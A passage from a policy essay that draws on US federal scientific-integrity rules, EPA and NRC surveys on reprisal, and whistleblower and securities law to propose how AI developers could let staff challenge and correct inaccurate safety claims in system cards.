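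The problem is who applies the rules. Each agency head must put a "senior appointee" in charge of judging alleged violations, either a presidential appointee or a non-career member of the senior executive service. The appointee may, but need not, consult officials with scientific expertise, and can refer employees for discipline. The process must include ways to correct scientific information after a violation. Unless another law requires otherwise, this process is the "sole and exclusive" way to handle such complaints, and the order gives nobody a right they can enforce in court.

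The order also returned agencies to the integrity policies they had on 19 January 2021 until they wrote new ones, and told them to abolish posts and offices created under President Biden's memorandum. In June, OSTP (2025), the White House science office, issued guidance explaining nine tenets, including reproducibility, unbiased peer review and openness about error. It told agencies to use "cautious, evidence-based language" in public communications, publish implementation plans by 22 August 2025 and report every year from 2026. The guidance focuses on how to do science and adds no independent judge. UCS warns in *With New Guidance, Trump Administration Deceptively Targets Scientific Integrity* that the officials in charge may lack relevant expertise.

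### What happened to the earlier policies

Agencies ended up in different positions. *A Not So Happy Anniversary* (Barbati-Dajches, 2026), a Union of Concerned Scientists review of agency websites a year after the order, found that the restored policies at NOAA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology described oversight vaguely, and that the National Science Foundation's named no one responsible for it. All three agencies had promised a scientific integrity officer in January 2025. The Department of Transportation, the FDA and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had removed their policies from the usual web addresses. NOAA is better off than this suggests, because its handbook sets out a procedure for complaints and its 2021 policy keeps the scientist's veto.

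The order did not cause all of the losses. NIH withdrew its policy earlier, objecting to its language on diversity and inclusion, according to Scientific American's *Trump Administration Cancels NIH Scientific Integrity Policy*. The Environmental Protection Agency removed its own policy in August 2025. *EPA deletes Biden-era scientific integrity policy* (Bravender and Reilly, 2025) reports that the agency had released it on 16 January, four days before the inauguration. A policy adopted that late had little chance of lasting. The Commerce Department did write a replacement, and its August 2026 order sends complaints to an officer who reports to the Deputy Secretary.

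Michaels and Wagner (2025) argued in *Fool's gold*, a *Science* editorial, that the order "officially empowers political appointees to override conclusions and interpretations of government scientists". Rep. Tonko's office similarly warned, in its *Letter to President Trump Re Restoring Gold Standard Science*, that senior political staff could "correct" scientific work on their own authority. *Ruse or Reform?* (Taylor, 2025) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, replied that critics cared more about their preferred policies than about rigour. Kratsios did not directly answer the criticism of the enforcement process. He argued that people appointed to represent the public should direct publicly funded research, and that democratic government needs protection from the "excessive influence of the scientific establishment".

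Holden Thorp, the journal's editor-in-chief, thought the fear of misuse was logical but said scientists had invited the order by being slow and defensive about their own errors, for example over retractions. Lupia, Goodman and five other research-integrity experts tried to work within the new rules in *A Response to OSTP Agency Guidance for Implementing Gold Standard Science* (2025). They asked agencies to state in their plans how scientists would remain free to communicate "any and all findings", and to hold criticisms of a claim to the same standard as the claim.

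Later events have mostly supported the critics. In June 2025 NOAA closed climate.gov, its main public site on climate science, and cited the order in a banner. *A Year in, the Trump Administration is Exercising “Gold Standard” Suppression of Science* (Gehrke and Pacenza, 2026) reports that the administration has not said which part of the order the site broke. Since November 2025 the CDC's page on autism has kept its heading that vaccines do not cause autism, but has added that this "is not an evidence-based claim". Gehrke and Pacenza monitor government websites for a group that opposes these changes, and their total of more than 1,000 cases of suppression depends on their own definition, but readers can check the CDC's wording themselves. An epidemiologist at the CDC who thought the page misstated the evidence would have to take the complaint through a process run by a political appointee.

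An AI company would reproduce this weakness if its chief executive picked the only person who could judge a challenge. Kratsios's argument about democracy would not justify this, because chief executives are not elected. *Envisioning Federal Scientific Integrity as a Tool to Protect Democracy*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Goldman, Barbati-Dajches and Reed of the Union of Concerned Scientists, explains why it is hard to decide where in an agency to place the officer. An officer in a research office is close to the science but lacks authority, while one near the top has authority but depends on the good faith of political leaders and may not feel able to act when the agency head is accused. In the Dorian case, the investigators could not reach senior Commerce officials. The essay's suggestions include publishing allegations from the public, so that an officer has outside support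 for pursuing awkward ones.

### Weaker job protection and fewer watchdogs

In June 2026 Trump turned about 8,000 career officials into at-will employees. Most are in the top grade of the general pay scale, and the group includes programme managers, heads of regional offices and senior public affairs officers, according to WXXI News' *Trump strips job protections from 8,000 federal workers* (2026). Including about 4,000 political appointees, the president can now dismiss some 12,000 of roughly 2 million federal workers at will. Most government scientists keep their protection, but senior public affairs officers approve what the public hears about scientists' work. An officer who sided with a scientist against the agency's leaders could now be dismissed without a stated reason.

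Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), called the change a matter of accountability, since officials who carry out policy should follow the elected president's directions. OPM also said that the new category, Schedule Policy/Career, preserves whistleblower protections and forbids loyalty tests. The Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) casts doubt on the claim about whistleblowers. An independent office investigates retaliation against whistleblowers, but the statute it works under does not cover jobs that influence policy. Agencies can still promise not to retaliate, but their staff then depend on their employer's promise, as company staff do. The head of the largest federal employees' union warned in FedScoop's *Nearly 8,000 federal positions lose workforce protections under Trump order* that people would now be afraid to report waste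 and fraud.

Inspectors general have also proved easier to remove than the law suggests. Less than a week into his second term, Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them, according to American Oversight's *Trump's Illegal Firing of Inspectors General*. A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that the dismissals were unlawful because Trump had not given Congress the required notice and reasons, but did not reinstate anyone.

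In October 2026, Judge Jesse Furman ruled that firings justified only by the president's constitutional powers violated civil service law and the separation of powers (Wagner, 2026, *Judge: ‘Article II’ firings violate separation of powers, civil service law*). An appeals court was due to consider the dismissal of two immigration judges that autumn, according to CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test of presidential power*. A private company that fires an at-will employee does not face such constitutional challenges.

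### Garcetti and official speech

The First Amendment restricts the government as an employer but not private companies. Even so, it gives government scientists who lose their statutory protection much less help in disputing an official statement than it appears to.

In 2000 Richard Ceballos, a deputy district attorney in Los Angeles, concluded that a sworn police statement used to get a search warrant was seriously wrong. It described what he thought was a separate roadway as a long driveway, and it mentioned tire tracks on a surface that might not have held any. Ceballos wrote a memo recommending that the office drop the case, but the office went ahead, and a court rejected the challenge to the warrant. Ceballos said his superiors then reassigned him, moved him to another courthouse and denied him a promotion. They attributed these decisions to staffing needs.

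In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the U.S. Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that public employees do not speak as citizens when they make statements as part of their official duties, so the Constitution does not protect them from discipline for those statements. The majority pointed to whistleblower laws as the proper safeguard. An earlier case had protected a teacher who criticised a school board's spending in a letter to a newspaper. A government scientist may therefore have more constitutional protection for writing to a newspaper than for sending a careful memo to a supervisor, whereas a correction channel needs stronger protection for the memo.

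Congress has filled part of this gap. A 2012 law protects disclosures that federal employees make as part of their normal duties. It also protects employees who reveal censorship of research, including efforts to "distort, misrepresent, or suppress" it, if they reasonably believe the censorship breaks the law or involves another serious wrong, such as a danger to the public. Officials in Schedule Policy/Career lose these protections. A private employer could adopt the same definition of censorship in its contracts, which would give its testers a protection that the Constitution does not give government scientists.

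### Private industries that must protect dissent

Regulated companies already have to accept that employees may contradict them. The Energy Department's contracts extend its differing professional opinion process to employees of the private firms that run its laboratories, who can use it to raise technical concerns about safety, health and the environment. These firms must tell staff about the process and may not retaliate against those who use it. The department can insist on this because it pays for the work, and a government buying AI models could set similar terms.

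The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can penalize nuclear plant owners that punish a worker for raising a safety concern. Its rules also forbid employment agreements that would discourage such reports, and require the information a plant gives the agency to be complete and accurate in all material respects. In 1996, after complaints of retaliation at the Millstone plant in Connecticut, the NRC ordered the owner to bring in an independent firm to oversee how it handled workers' concerns. The NRC lifted the order in 1999. Such an order would be very hard to obtain without a regulator that can keep a plant shut.

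Boeing is a closer match for an AI developer because its own employees help judge its product. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises a unit of Boeing's staff to approve parts of aircraft designs on its behalf. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents perceived potential undue pressure. Two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Congress responded in 2020 by making it unlawful for supervisors to interfere with these employees' work for the FAA and by protecting their right to contact the agency directly. An expert panel required by Congress reported in 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, though managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff rankings. A rule for AI testers would need to cover both.

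Finance relies more on signatures. Since 2002, the chief executive and finance chief of every listed company have had to certify that, to their knowledge, its periodic reports contain no material falsehoods. Knowingly certifying a false report is a crime. Many companies also ask lower-level managers to certify their own parts of the reports, so a manager who knows a figure is wrong has to either report it or sign a false statement.

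Around 2000, some stock analysts publicly praised shares that they disparaged in private emails. A 2003 rule requires each research report to include a statement that it accurately reflects the analyst's personal views, and to disclose whether any of the analyst's pay depended on those views. The reforms also limited investment bankers' power to approve research before publication or retaliate against the analysts who wrote it. An AI developer could print a similar statement under each test result, saying that the passage fairly describes the findings and that nobody's pay depended on it. The statement could omit the tester's name if necessary.

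Certifying a report does not protect the signer from being fired. Trevor Murray, a strategist at the bank UBS, told a supervisor that trading staff were pressing him to skew reports that he had to certify as his own view. The bank dismissed him in 2012. A jury awarded Murray about $900,000, and in 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that he didn't have to prove that UBS intended to retaliate, only that his complaint contributed to the dismissal. But in 2025 a lower court ordered a new trial because of how the judge had instructed the jury. A tester at an AI company could expect a similar wait, which is a good reason to have an arbitrator decide such complaints within weeks.

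### Contracts and charters

Without a regulator, a developer has to restrict itself. It can do this through commitments, which differ mostly in who can enforce them and how easily the company can withdraw them.

| Instrument | Who can enforce it | How the company can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Company policy | Usually nobody | Managers rewrite it |
| Employment contract | The employee | By agreement, or by changing the terms for new staff |
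| Contract with an outside evaluator | The evaluator | By letting it expire |
| Warranty to customers that the system card is accurate | The customer | In the next contract |
| Company charter | Shareholders | A vote of the board and then of shareholders |

Customer warranties deserve more attention because they would give a developer's sales department a reason to want testers to check its public claims. Under a warranty, a hospital that bought a model partly because of a false claim in its system card could demand compensation. Lawyers would probably try to limit the warranty to a few measured results, which are also the claims staff can check best.

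The charter is the best place for the basic structure. It could give an independent director the final decision on appeals and require the company to announce any change to the channel 60 days before it takes effect. Details such as time limits belong in contracts, so that changing a deadline doesn't require a shareholder vote. Charters can still be changed. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of outsiders with the power to choose some of the company's directors, and Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Federal scientists have learned that their rules can be revoked quickly, but a company would at least have to argue for a charter change in front of its shareholders.

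### Securities law after Anthropic's listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, which brought its safety claims under securities law, where more money is at stake than under SB 53. Securities law also reaches beyond catastrophic risk to any false statement that a reasonable investor would consider important, whether it concerns a cyberattack, a leak of customers' data or a safeguard that doesn't work.

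The legal standard depends on where the claim appears. Investors who bought shares in the offering can sue over a materially false statement in the registration documents without proving intent to deceive. For a blog post or an interview, they must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that even a sincere opinion in registration documents can mislead if the company leaves out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to hear. So "we believe the model gives attackers no meaningful help" could expose a company to liability if it appeared in a prospectus that didn't disclose that a third of the test runs had failed, though a court might decide that one test did not matter enough to investors.

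Regulators have already used this law against a safety claim. After the first 737 MAX crash, Boeing issued a press release calling the aircraft "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". The Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that Boeing and its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, already knew that a flight control system posed a continuing safety problem. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million and Muilenburg $1 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying the findings. The case also included what Muilenburg told analysts and reporters after the second crash, so the law covers executives' spoken claims too.

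A stock market listing also helps staff who object. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report what they reasonably believe to be securities fraud or a deception of shareholders, even if they tell only a supervisor. In 2014 the Supreme Court extended this protection to some employees of listed companies' contractors, which might help an outside evaluator. An Anthropic tester who thinks a false sentence in a system card is deceiving investors now has a protected way to complain internally, but one who thinks the sentence is merely careless still does not.

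Securities law may also make companies worse at correcting themselves. A written challenge is evidence of what the company knew, so its lawyers may prefer that staff raise doubts by phone. Courts often dismiss vague claims such as "committed to safety" as too general to mislead an investor, which gives companies a reason to make fewer claims that anyone can check. But a quick correction limits the damage. Suppose a false claim adds $1 to the share price and investors buy 10 million shares a day. Potential losses grow by up to $10 million for each trading day that the claim stands, so a panel that rules in five days limits them to about $50 million. A listed company should also publish any material correction to everyone at once, because it can't tell favoured investors first.

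### Objections to a staff veto

The usual objection to letting employees veto what a company publishes is that the company is legally responsible for the words, so it should choose them. The Supreme Court accepted a similar point in Garcetti when it wrote that employers "need a significant degree of control over their employees' words and actions". But a veto like NOAA's, which covers only the description of a scientist's own results, cannot make the company say anything. Listed companies already accept a comparable limit, because they can't properly file their annual accounts if the chief financial officer refuses to sign.

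Some managers will worry that safety staff would use a veto for political ends, since many safety staff have strong views on slowing development. The limits proposed earlier for the veto mostly address this, because a tester who thinks the whole industry should stop would have no more power over an accurate sentence than anyone else. Managers worry less about the opposite bias in staff who hold shares.

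The objection that companies would publish less is harder to answer. A developer that needs forty people's approval might cut its system card to ten safe paragraphs, or assign the sensitive tests to people who never object. An agency can't shrink its reports so easily when a statute requires them. The veto therefore needs to come with a list of required contents. That list should include every test the company's safety framework calls for, and the line "results withheld: no agreed wording" wherever a veto leaves a gap. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to publish some of this. No rule can stop a company from choosing timid testers, though an outside evaluator who interviews them might notice.

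Finally, a veto could turn testers into scapegoats. If a claim a tester approved turns out to be false, the company can say that its own expert signed it. In finance, the chief executive signs the certificate that carries the most responsibility, and AI developers should copy that too. The tester would sign only that a passage matches the findings, while an executive would sign for the whole document, including what it leaves out.

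## Checking whether a channel works

A company can adopt all of these rules and still have a channel that nobody uses. Directors see only the figures management sends them, regulators see less, and employees mostly hear stories about the last person who complained. To check whether the channel works, all three groups can ask for the same six numbers.

### What to count

| Measure | How to work it out | How it can mislead |
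|---|---|---|
| Statements reviewed before release | Draw a random sample of public safety claims and count those that the responsible testers saw first | The company samples only system cards and leaves out interviews |
| Challenges filed | Count all of them, including those settled on the first day | A low number can mean few errors or frightened staff |
| Time to decision | Give the median and the longest, including open cases | The slowest cases drop out if only closed ones count |
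| Share upheld | Divide upheld challenges by those decided, and list withdrawals separately | Settled challenges may not appear as upheld |
| Corrections published | Divide by the number of upheld challenges | The company may count silent edits |
| Objectors a year later | Compare their ratings, pay and jobs with those of similar colleagues | The numbers are usually tiny |

The share of complaints upheld depends heavily on which complaints the company counts in the total. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Further Efforts Needed to Uphold Scientific Integrity Policy at EPA* (2020) breaks down the 85 allegations that the Environmental Protection Agency's scientific integrity programme received between February 2012 and March 2020. The programme upheld 20, rejected 25, was still looking into 12 and passed six to the inspector general. Complainants withdrew another 12, and the other ten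 had nothing to do with scientific integrity. The programme upheld 24% of all the allegations, but 44% of the 45 it decided. A director should see the whole breakdown and ask about the withdrawals, because people withdraw complaints both when someone fixes the problem and when someone pressures them to.

A complaint can also succeed without a finding. One EPA employee alleged that managers were holding up a report that had been in preparation for several years. The scientific integrity officer talked to the manager, and the report came out a week later. The inspector general fairly criticised the agency's annual report for not explaining whether anyone had broken the policy.

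An average response time can hide open cases. Suppose a company closes ten challenges in three days each and leaves two unanswered for 60 days. It can truthfully report an average of three days for closed cases. Including the two open cases raises the average to 12.5 days, and it will keep rising while they stay open. Counts of new cases can also hide a backlog. The EPA received 17 new allegations in fiscal 2020 and closed five, then received eight and closed one the next year, according to its *2021 Annual Report on Scientific Integrity*. The number of open allegations grew by 19 over the two years, which neither year's count of new cases would show.

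One useful measure is who found each error first, which outsiders can work out without the company's help. Microsoft corrected its denial about the tests in India only after a former OpenAI employee went to a newspaper. If nearly all of a company's corrections follow press stories, either its staff are missing the errors or nobody is acting on what they say. Published ratings of companies' policies help less, since they mostly score what a company has written down.

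### When nobody files

NOAA's scientific integrity report for fiscal 2022 was one page long and disclosed little except that the agency had investigated no cases that year, according to PEER. The group said the report gave a false picture of tranquillity. It pointed to a former NOAA scientist's account of years of suppression over losses of North Atlantic right whales, the unexplained collapse of Alaskan crab populations, and poor protection for the observers who record what fishing boats catch.

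These examples don't prove that the zero was wrong. A collapse in crab numbers is not in itself a breach of scientific integrity, and PEER did not show that anyone had filed a complaint about any of the three in fiscal 2022. Its criticism of NOAA's confidentiality rule is stronger. Under the agency's handbook, complainants who disclose an allegation lose the right to updates on it. PEER read this as grounds for dropping the case, which goes further than the words it quoted. But the rule does discourage complainants from disclosing their allegations, and they are the only people outside the programme who could contradict its count.

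"No cases investigated" could mean that nobody complained, that the officer screened out every complaint, or that the officer settled them all informally. Reporting the number of complaints received would distinguish the first possibility from the other two. The EPA's report for fiscal 2021 listed 93 requests for advice as well as eight new allegations, which at least shows that staff were contacting the programme.

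A count of complaints received can't show how many people kept quiet, so someone has to ask them. In an invented example, all 400 of a developer's staff answer an anonymous survey. Forty say that they saw the company make a misleading public claim about safety in the past year, but the channel received no challenges.

The survey needs a question about which claim each person saw, because people who saw the same claim may have decided together whether to challenge it. Suppose one in four people who see a misleading claim would normally file a challenge. If the 40 people decided independently, the chance that none would file is 0.75⁴⁰, or about 1 in 100,000, so something seems to be stopping them. But if they saw only four different claims, and those who saw the same one made a single decision together, the chance is 0.75⁴, or 32%, and the lack of challenges could easily be luck.

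It also has to ask what they did about it. Suppose the answers are:

- 22 told the writer, who corrected the sentence within a day
- 6 had never heard of the channel
- 7 thought a challenge would change nothing
- 5 were afraid of the consequences

The first group is good news, and the company could encourage more of it. An email would be enough for the six. The main problem is the remaining twelve, who already know how to file, so more training on that wouldn't help them. Seven of them need to see that a challenge has led to a correction, and the other five need to see that someone who objected kept their job.

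### The EPA's 2018 survey

The EPA's inspector general ran a similar survey of 18,377 employees and contractors in November and December 2018, and 4,320 replied. Among respondents who worked on science, 394 of 2,786 (14%) said they had experienced a possible violation of the scientific integrity policy and had not reported it. Of these, 251 described interference by a manager or senior leader and 175 described the suppression or delay of a report, though respondents could choose more than one type of violation. Common reasons for not reporting were fear of retaliation and a belief that reporting would make no difference.

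Of 207 respondents who had reported something, 133 thought the agency had not handled the matter promptly and 144 thought it had not been objective. Some had only told a supervisor, so these figures don't measure the formal programme alone. Many complained that they never learned the outcome. More than half of the science staff did not know they could ask the scientific integrity officer for advice without making a formal allegation.

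The survey's main weakness is its low response rate, 23.5%. People with a grievance may have been more likely to answer, or the most frightened may have stayed away. Even if nobody among the other 14,000 had anything to report, the 394 would be 2% of everyone who received the survey. They also far outnumber the 85 formal allegations the programme had received in eight years, though several of them may have been describing the same event. The survey recorded what people believed, and nobody checked whether the 394 incidents broke the policy.

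An earlier EPA survey, which ran from November 2015 to January 2016, allows a rough comparison:

| Science staff who said that | 2016 survey | 2018 survey |
|---|---|---|
| They knew how to report a lapse | 41% | 50% |
| They could voice scientific opinions at work without fear of retaliation | 72% | 57% |
| They could review, correct and approve documents that carried their name or opinion | 69% | 58% |

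The two surveys did not cover quite the same people, and a new administration had taken office between them. Still, knowledge of the procedure improved while trust in it fell, so anyone who judges a channel by its training records could miss a loss of trust. The last row is the most useful for an AI developer. The policy promised that right to every scientist in the agency, but four in ten of those with a basis to judge did not agree that they had it. A company should ask its testers the same question instead of assuming that a written policy has given them the right.

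The inspector general's auditors also looked at cases where the accused was powerful, and identified two high-profile ones among the first 79 allegations. In one, the programme had still not convened a review panel by November 2019, because members of the scientific integrity committee were reluctant to judge senior officials or political appointees. An engineer deciding whether to trust a company's channel could learn more than any average would show by asking what happened the last time somebody challenged an executive's statement.

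A channel also needs to publicise its successes. In 2017 the EPA's public affairs office cancelled talks by three scientists at a workshop on Narragansett Bay, and five employees complained. The agency's head accepted the complaint in a letter to Congress that December. Yet the programme did not mention the outcome at its annual staff meeting the following June, although it reported other upheld complaints. Employees who had followed the case could reasonably have concluded that nothing had come of it.

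Later results were no better. In a survey covering 2019 and 2020, 56% of 2,265 respondents disagreed that EPA scientists could work knowing they were protected from pressure to alter their findings (EPA (2023)). About 31% disagreed that people felt free to dissent without harming their careers, according to PEER's *EPA Scientific Integrity Survey Highlights* (2021). *Some EPA Science Integrity Lapses Unreported, Survey Says* (Lee (2021)) reported that nearly one in six respondents still had unreported allegations from the Trump years, even though the new administration had promised to put science first, so a change in leadership alone does not bring out old complaints.

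### The NRC's study of reprisal

In January 2018, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) internally circulated a study of reprisal and the "chilling effect" among its own staff. Reprisal included harassment by colleagues as well as punishment by managers, and the chilling effect was the belief that speaking up will lead to reprisal or achieve nothing. The agency's Office of Enforcement combined existing staff surveys, complaints data, a focus group and feedback from people who had used the dissent processes. Most of the study is public in NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018).

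In the 2015 staff survey, 77% thought it was safe to speak up at the agency, up from 45% in 1998. But 20% had heard of someone in the past year who got a negative reaction after raising a differing view. About a third thought that using the non-concurrence process or filing a differing professional opinion harmed a person's career, and about half didn't know. About 15% would not use the processes, and 82% of those, or about 12% of all staff, gave fear of negative consequences as the reason.

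Formal complaints gave a very different impression. The Office of Enforcement could find only about five reports of reprisal in three years, and could not tell how they had ended. No single office collected the reports, so the Office of Enforcement might have counted a complaint twice if two offices had handled it. An AI company could easily have the same problem if its helpline, legal department and personnel office all receive complaints.

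The study found that the data did not conclusively show widespread reprisal or a "chilled work environment". Critics outside the agency disagreed, including Lochbaum (2018) in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*. The agency's own practice gives the critics some support. When 20% or more of workers at a nuclear plant say they fear retaliation, the NRC has historically treated this as something the plant's managers may need to address. The study put the equivalent figure for the NRC's own employees at about 20%.

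Lochbaum also notes that Renee Pedersen, who wrote the study, had managed both dissent programmes for many years. Her findings call for caution because she was partly assessing her own work, but she also knew where to look for problems, and the findings were unflattering. Congress later required the NRC to report on how it was acting on the recommendations that followed. A company's board could ask for a similar report a year after any review of its channel.

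The surveys covered the climate and what staff had heard, but not whether they had experienced reprisal themselves, a gap that a company can avoid. The Office of Enforcement did survey people who had filed dissents, and many believed that filing had led to lower ratings, exclusion from work or missed promotions. The agency blacked out the numbers before releasing the study because so few people had filed that readers might have identified them.

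In 2010 the NRC's inspector general checked personnel records, rather than perceptions, to follow up claims that managers had marked people down for filing non-concurrences. The auditors confirmed that several filers had received a lower rating in their next appraisal, but could not show that their objections were the cause.

That is nearly impossible to show from one year's figures, because so few people file challenges. Suppose that at the invented company of 400, ten people file challenges and four of them get a lower rating the next year, compared with 20% of their colleagues. If objecting made no difference, the chance of four or more lower ratings out of ten would still be about 12%. If the same thing happened three years in a row, for a total of 12 out of 30, the chance would fall to about 1%, and the company would need to explain the pattern. So the board should keep the figures for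 several years and let an outside auditor see the individual files, since publishing them would expose the objectors.

### Complaints and later lawsuits

A rise in the number of challenges is not necessarily bad news. The accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch examined records from the internal reporting systems of US companies and found that companies whose employees used these systems more tended to face fewer lawsuits afterwards. This is an association, and better-run companies may simply have both more open staff and fewer legal troubles. Most internal reports also concern matters such as personnel disputes, and lawsuits are a poor measure of false safety claims. Still, the result is evidence against giving managers a bonus for keeping complaints down.

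### Robinson's resignation and the argument from culture

Senior people who quit to complain in public have usually decided that complaining internally would achieve little. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and left in autumn 2026, came close to saying this. He thought he should have stayed and fought to change the company's thinking, but found this nearly impossible at the speed the company was moving, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic the month before with a similar warning.

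One resignation is weak evidence of how well a correction channel works, and people who criticize a company publicly when they leave are not typical of those who leave. A company could have an outsider ask all departing safety staff whether they ever thought a public claim was wrong and what they did about it. The NRC surveys its departing employees, and 7% of those who responded between 2014 and early 2017 named fear of reprisal as a factor in their decision to leave.

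Robinson's argument is a problem for anyone proposing a correction channel, because a channel is one more rule. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) summarised his view as "the problem isn't a missing rule. It's the culture." In his account, people who have succeeded through confidence assume they can fix problems as they come up, and a company run that way leaves too little time for care.

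His position is less absolute than the summary. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* reports that he described the issue as one of culture as well as rules, and thought stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside the companies. In the interview published by Simon (2026), *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, he compared what AI needs with a commercial airport, where a tired mechanic can tick the wrong box without causing a disaster because other safeguards catch the mistake. He said the government could make such redundancy an expectation, which would itself be a rule.

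OpenAI replied that it was keeping its models manageable, strengthening security in its research and testing environments, working more with outside evaluators and improving real-time monitoring. Days before the essay appeared, it had cancelled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which had done badly in alignment tests, so its testers' findings could evidently stop a launch. In its reply, OpenAI did not say whether those findings could also change a sentence in a system card.

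The EPA surveys support Robinson's view, since staff learned the rules but trusted them less. The NRC's history points the other way. The share of its staff who thought it safe to speak up rose by 32 percentage points between 1998 and 2015, while the agency was overhauling one dissent programme and creating another. Nobody can show that the programmes caused the rise, and there was no significant improvement after 2009. But cultures can evidently change, and the nuclear plants and airports that Robinson admires depend on written procedures at every step. A channel seems worth having even where the culture is poor, as long as somebody checks whether people use it.

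Two more figures would help a board test the complaint about pace: the share of reviewers who had less than the promised time to read their passage, and the number of launch dates that moved because a reviewer had not finished. If reviewers never need more time, they may be working quickly or not reading closely.

### Test cases

Companies hire people to attack their own computer systems, and a board can test a correction channel in much the same way. Before a draft system card goes to its reviewers, a small team that answers to the board could alter 20 sentences, changing a number here and dropping a caveat there, and keep a sealed list. Suppose the reviewers find 15 of the 20, or 75%. They also find 12 genuine errors. If genuine errors are as hard to spot as planted ones, the draft contained about

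12 / 0.75 = 16

genuine errors, and about four are still there. Planted errors are probably easier to spot, so the real number left is likely to be higher. The team must restore every altered sentence before publication, and a second person should check the final card against the sealed list, since publishing a planted error would be an embarrassing way to fail.

The board can also test what happens after publication. A volunteer challenges a published sentence that the board knows is wrong, without warning the official who receives the challenge, and the board times the response. At least one test should concern something an executive said. Another should be a weak challenge that ought to fail, because a panel that upholds everything is not checking the evidence. Staff should know that the company runs these tests, but not when, and the volunteer needs a written promise that nobody will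 hold the challenge against them.

### Anonymous surveys and outside audits

An outside firm should run the staff survey and keep the raw answers, as with the interviews for a risk report. The survey should cover events in the past year, such as whether the person saw a misleading claim, told anyone about it or suffered for doing so, because answers about attitudes are harder to act on, even if they are easier to give. The wording should stay the same each year. The board should also watch the response rate, because the NRC's study noted that a falling rate might itself reflect dissatisfaction with how managers had responded to earlier surveys.

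An audit avoids the biggest weakness of surveys, which is that staff may not know a claim is wrong or may not say so. Outside evaluators take a random sample of the year's public safety claims and check each one against the records. Suppose they check 50 claims and find two that would materially mislead a reader. That is 4%, but with such a small sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 14%. If the company published 1,000 safety claims that year, the best estimate is that 40 were misleading, and the low end is about five.

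Comparing this figure with the channel's own records helps explain why staff filed no challenges. If the audit also found no errors, the company may simply write carefully. If the auditors found two errors in 50 sentences, the channel is failing, however good its policy looks. The audit's value depends on the evaluators' access to the logs and their freedom to publish their findings, and current contracts differ considerably on both. For each error, the auditors should also find the person who ran the test, ask in private whether they had noticed the mistake, and if they had, ask why they didn't file a challenge.
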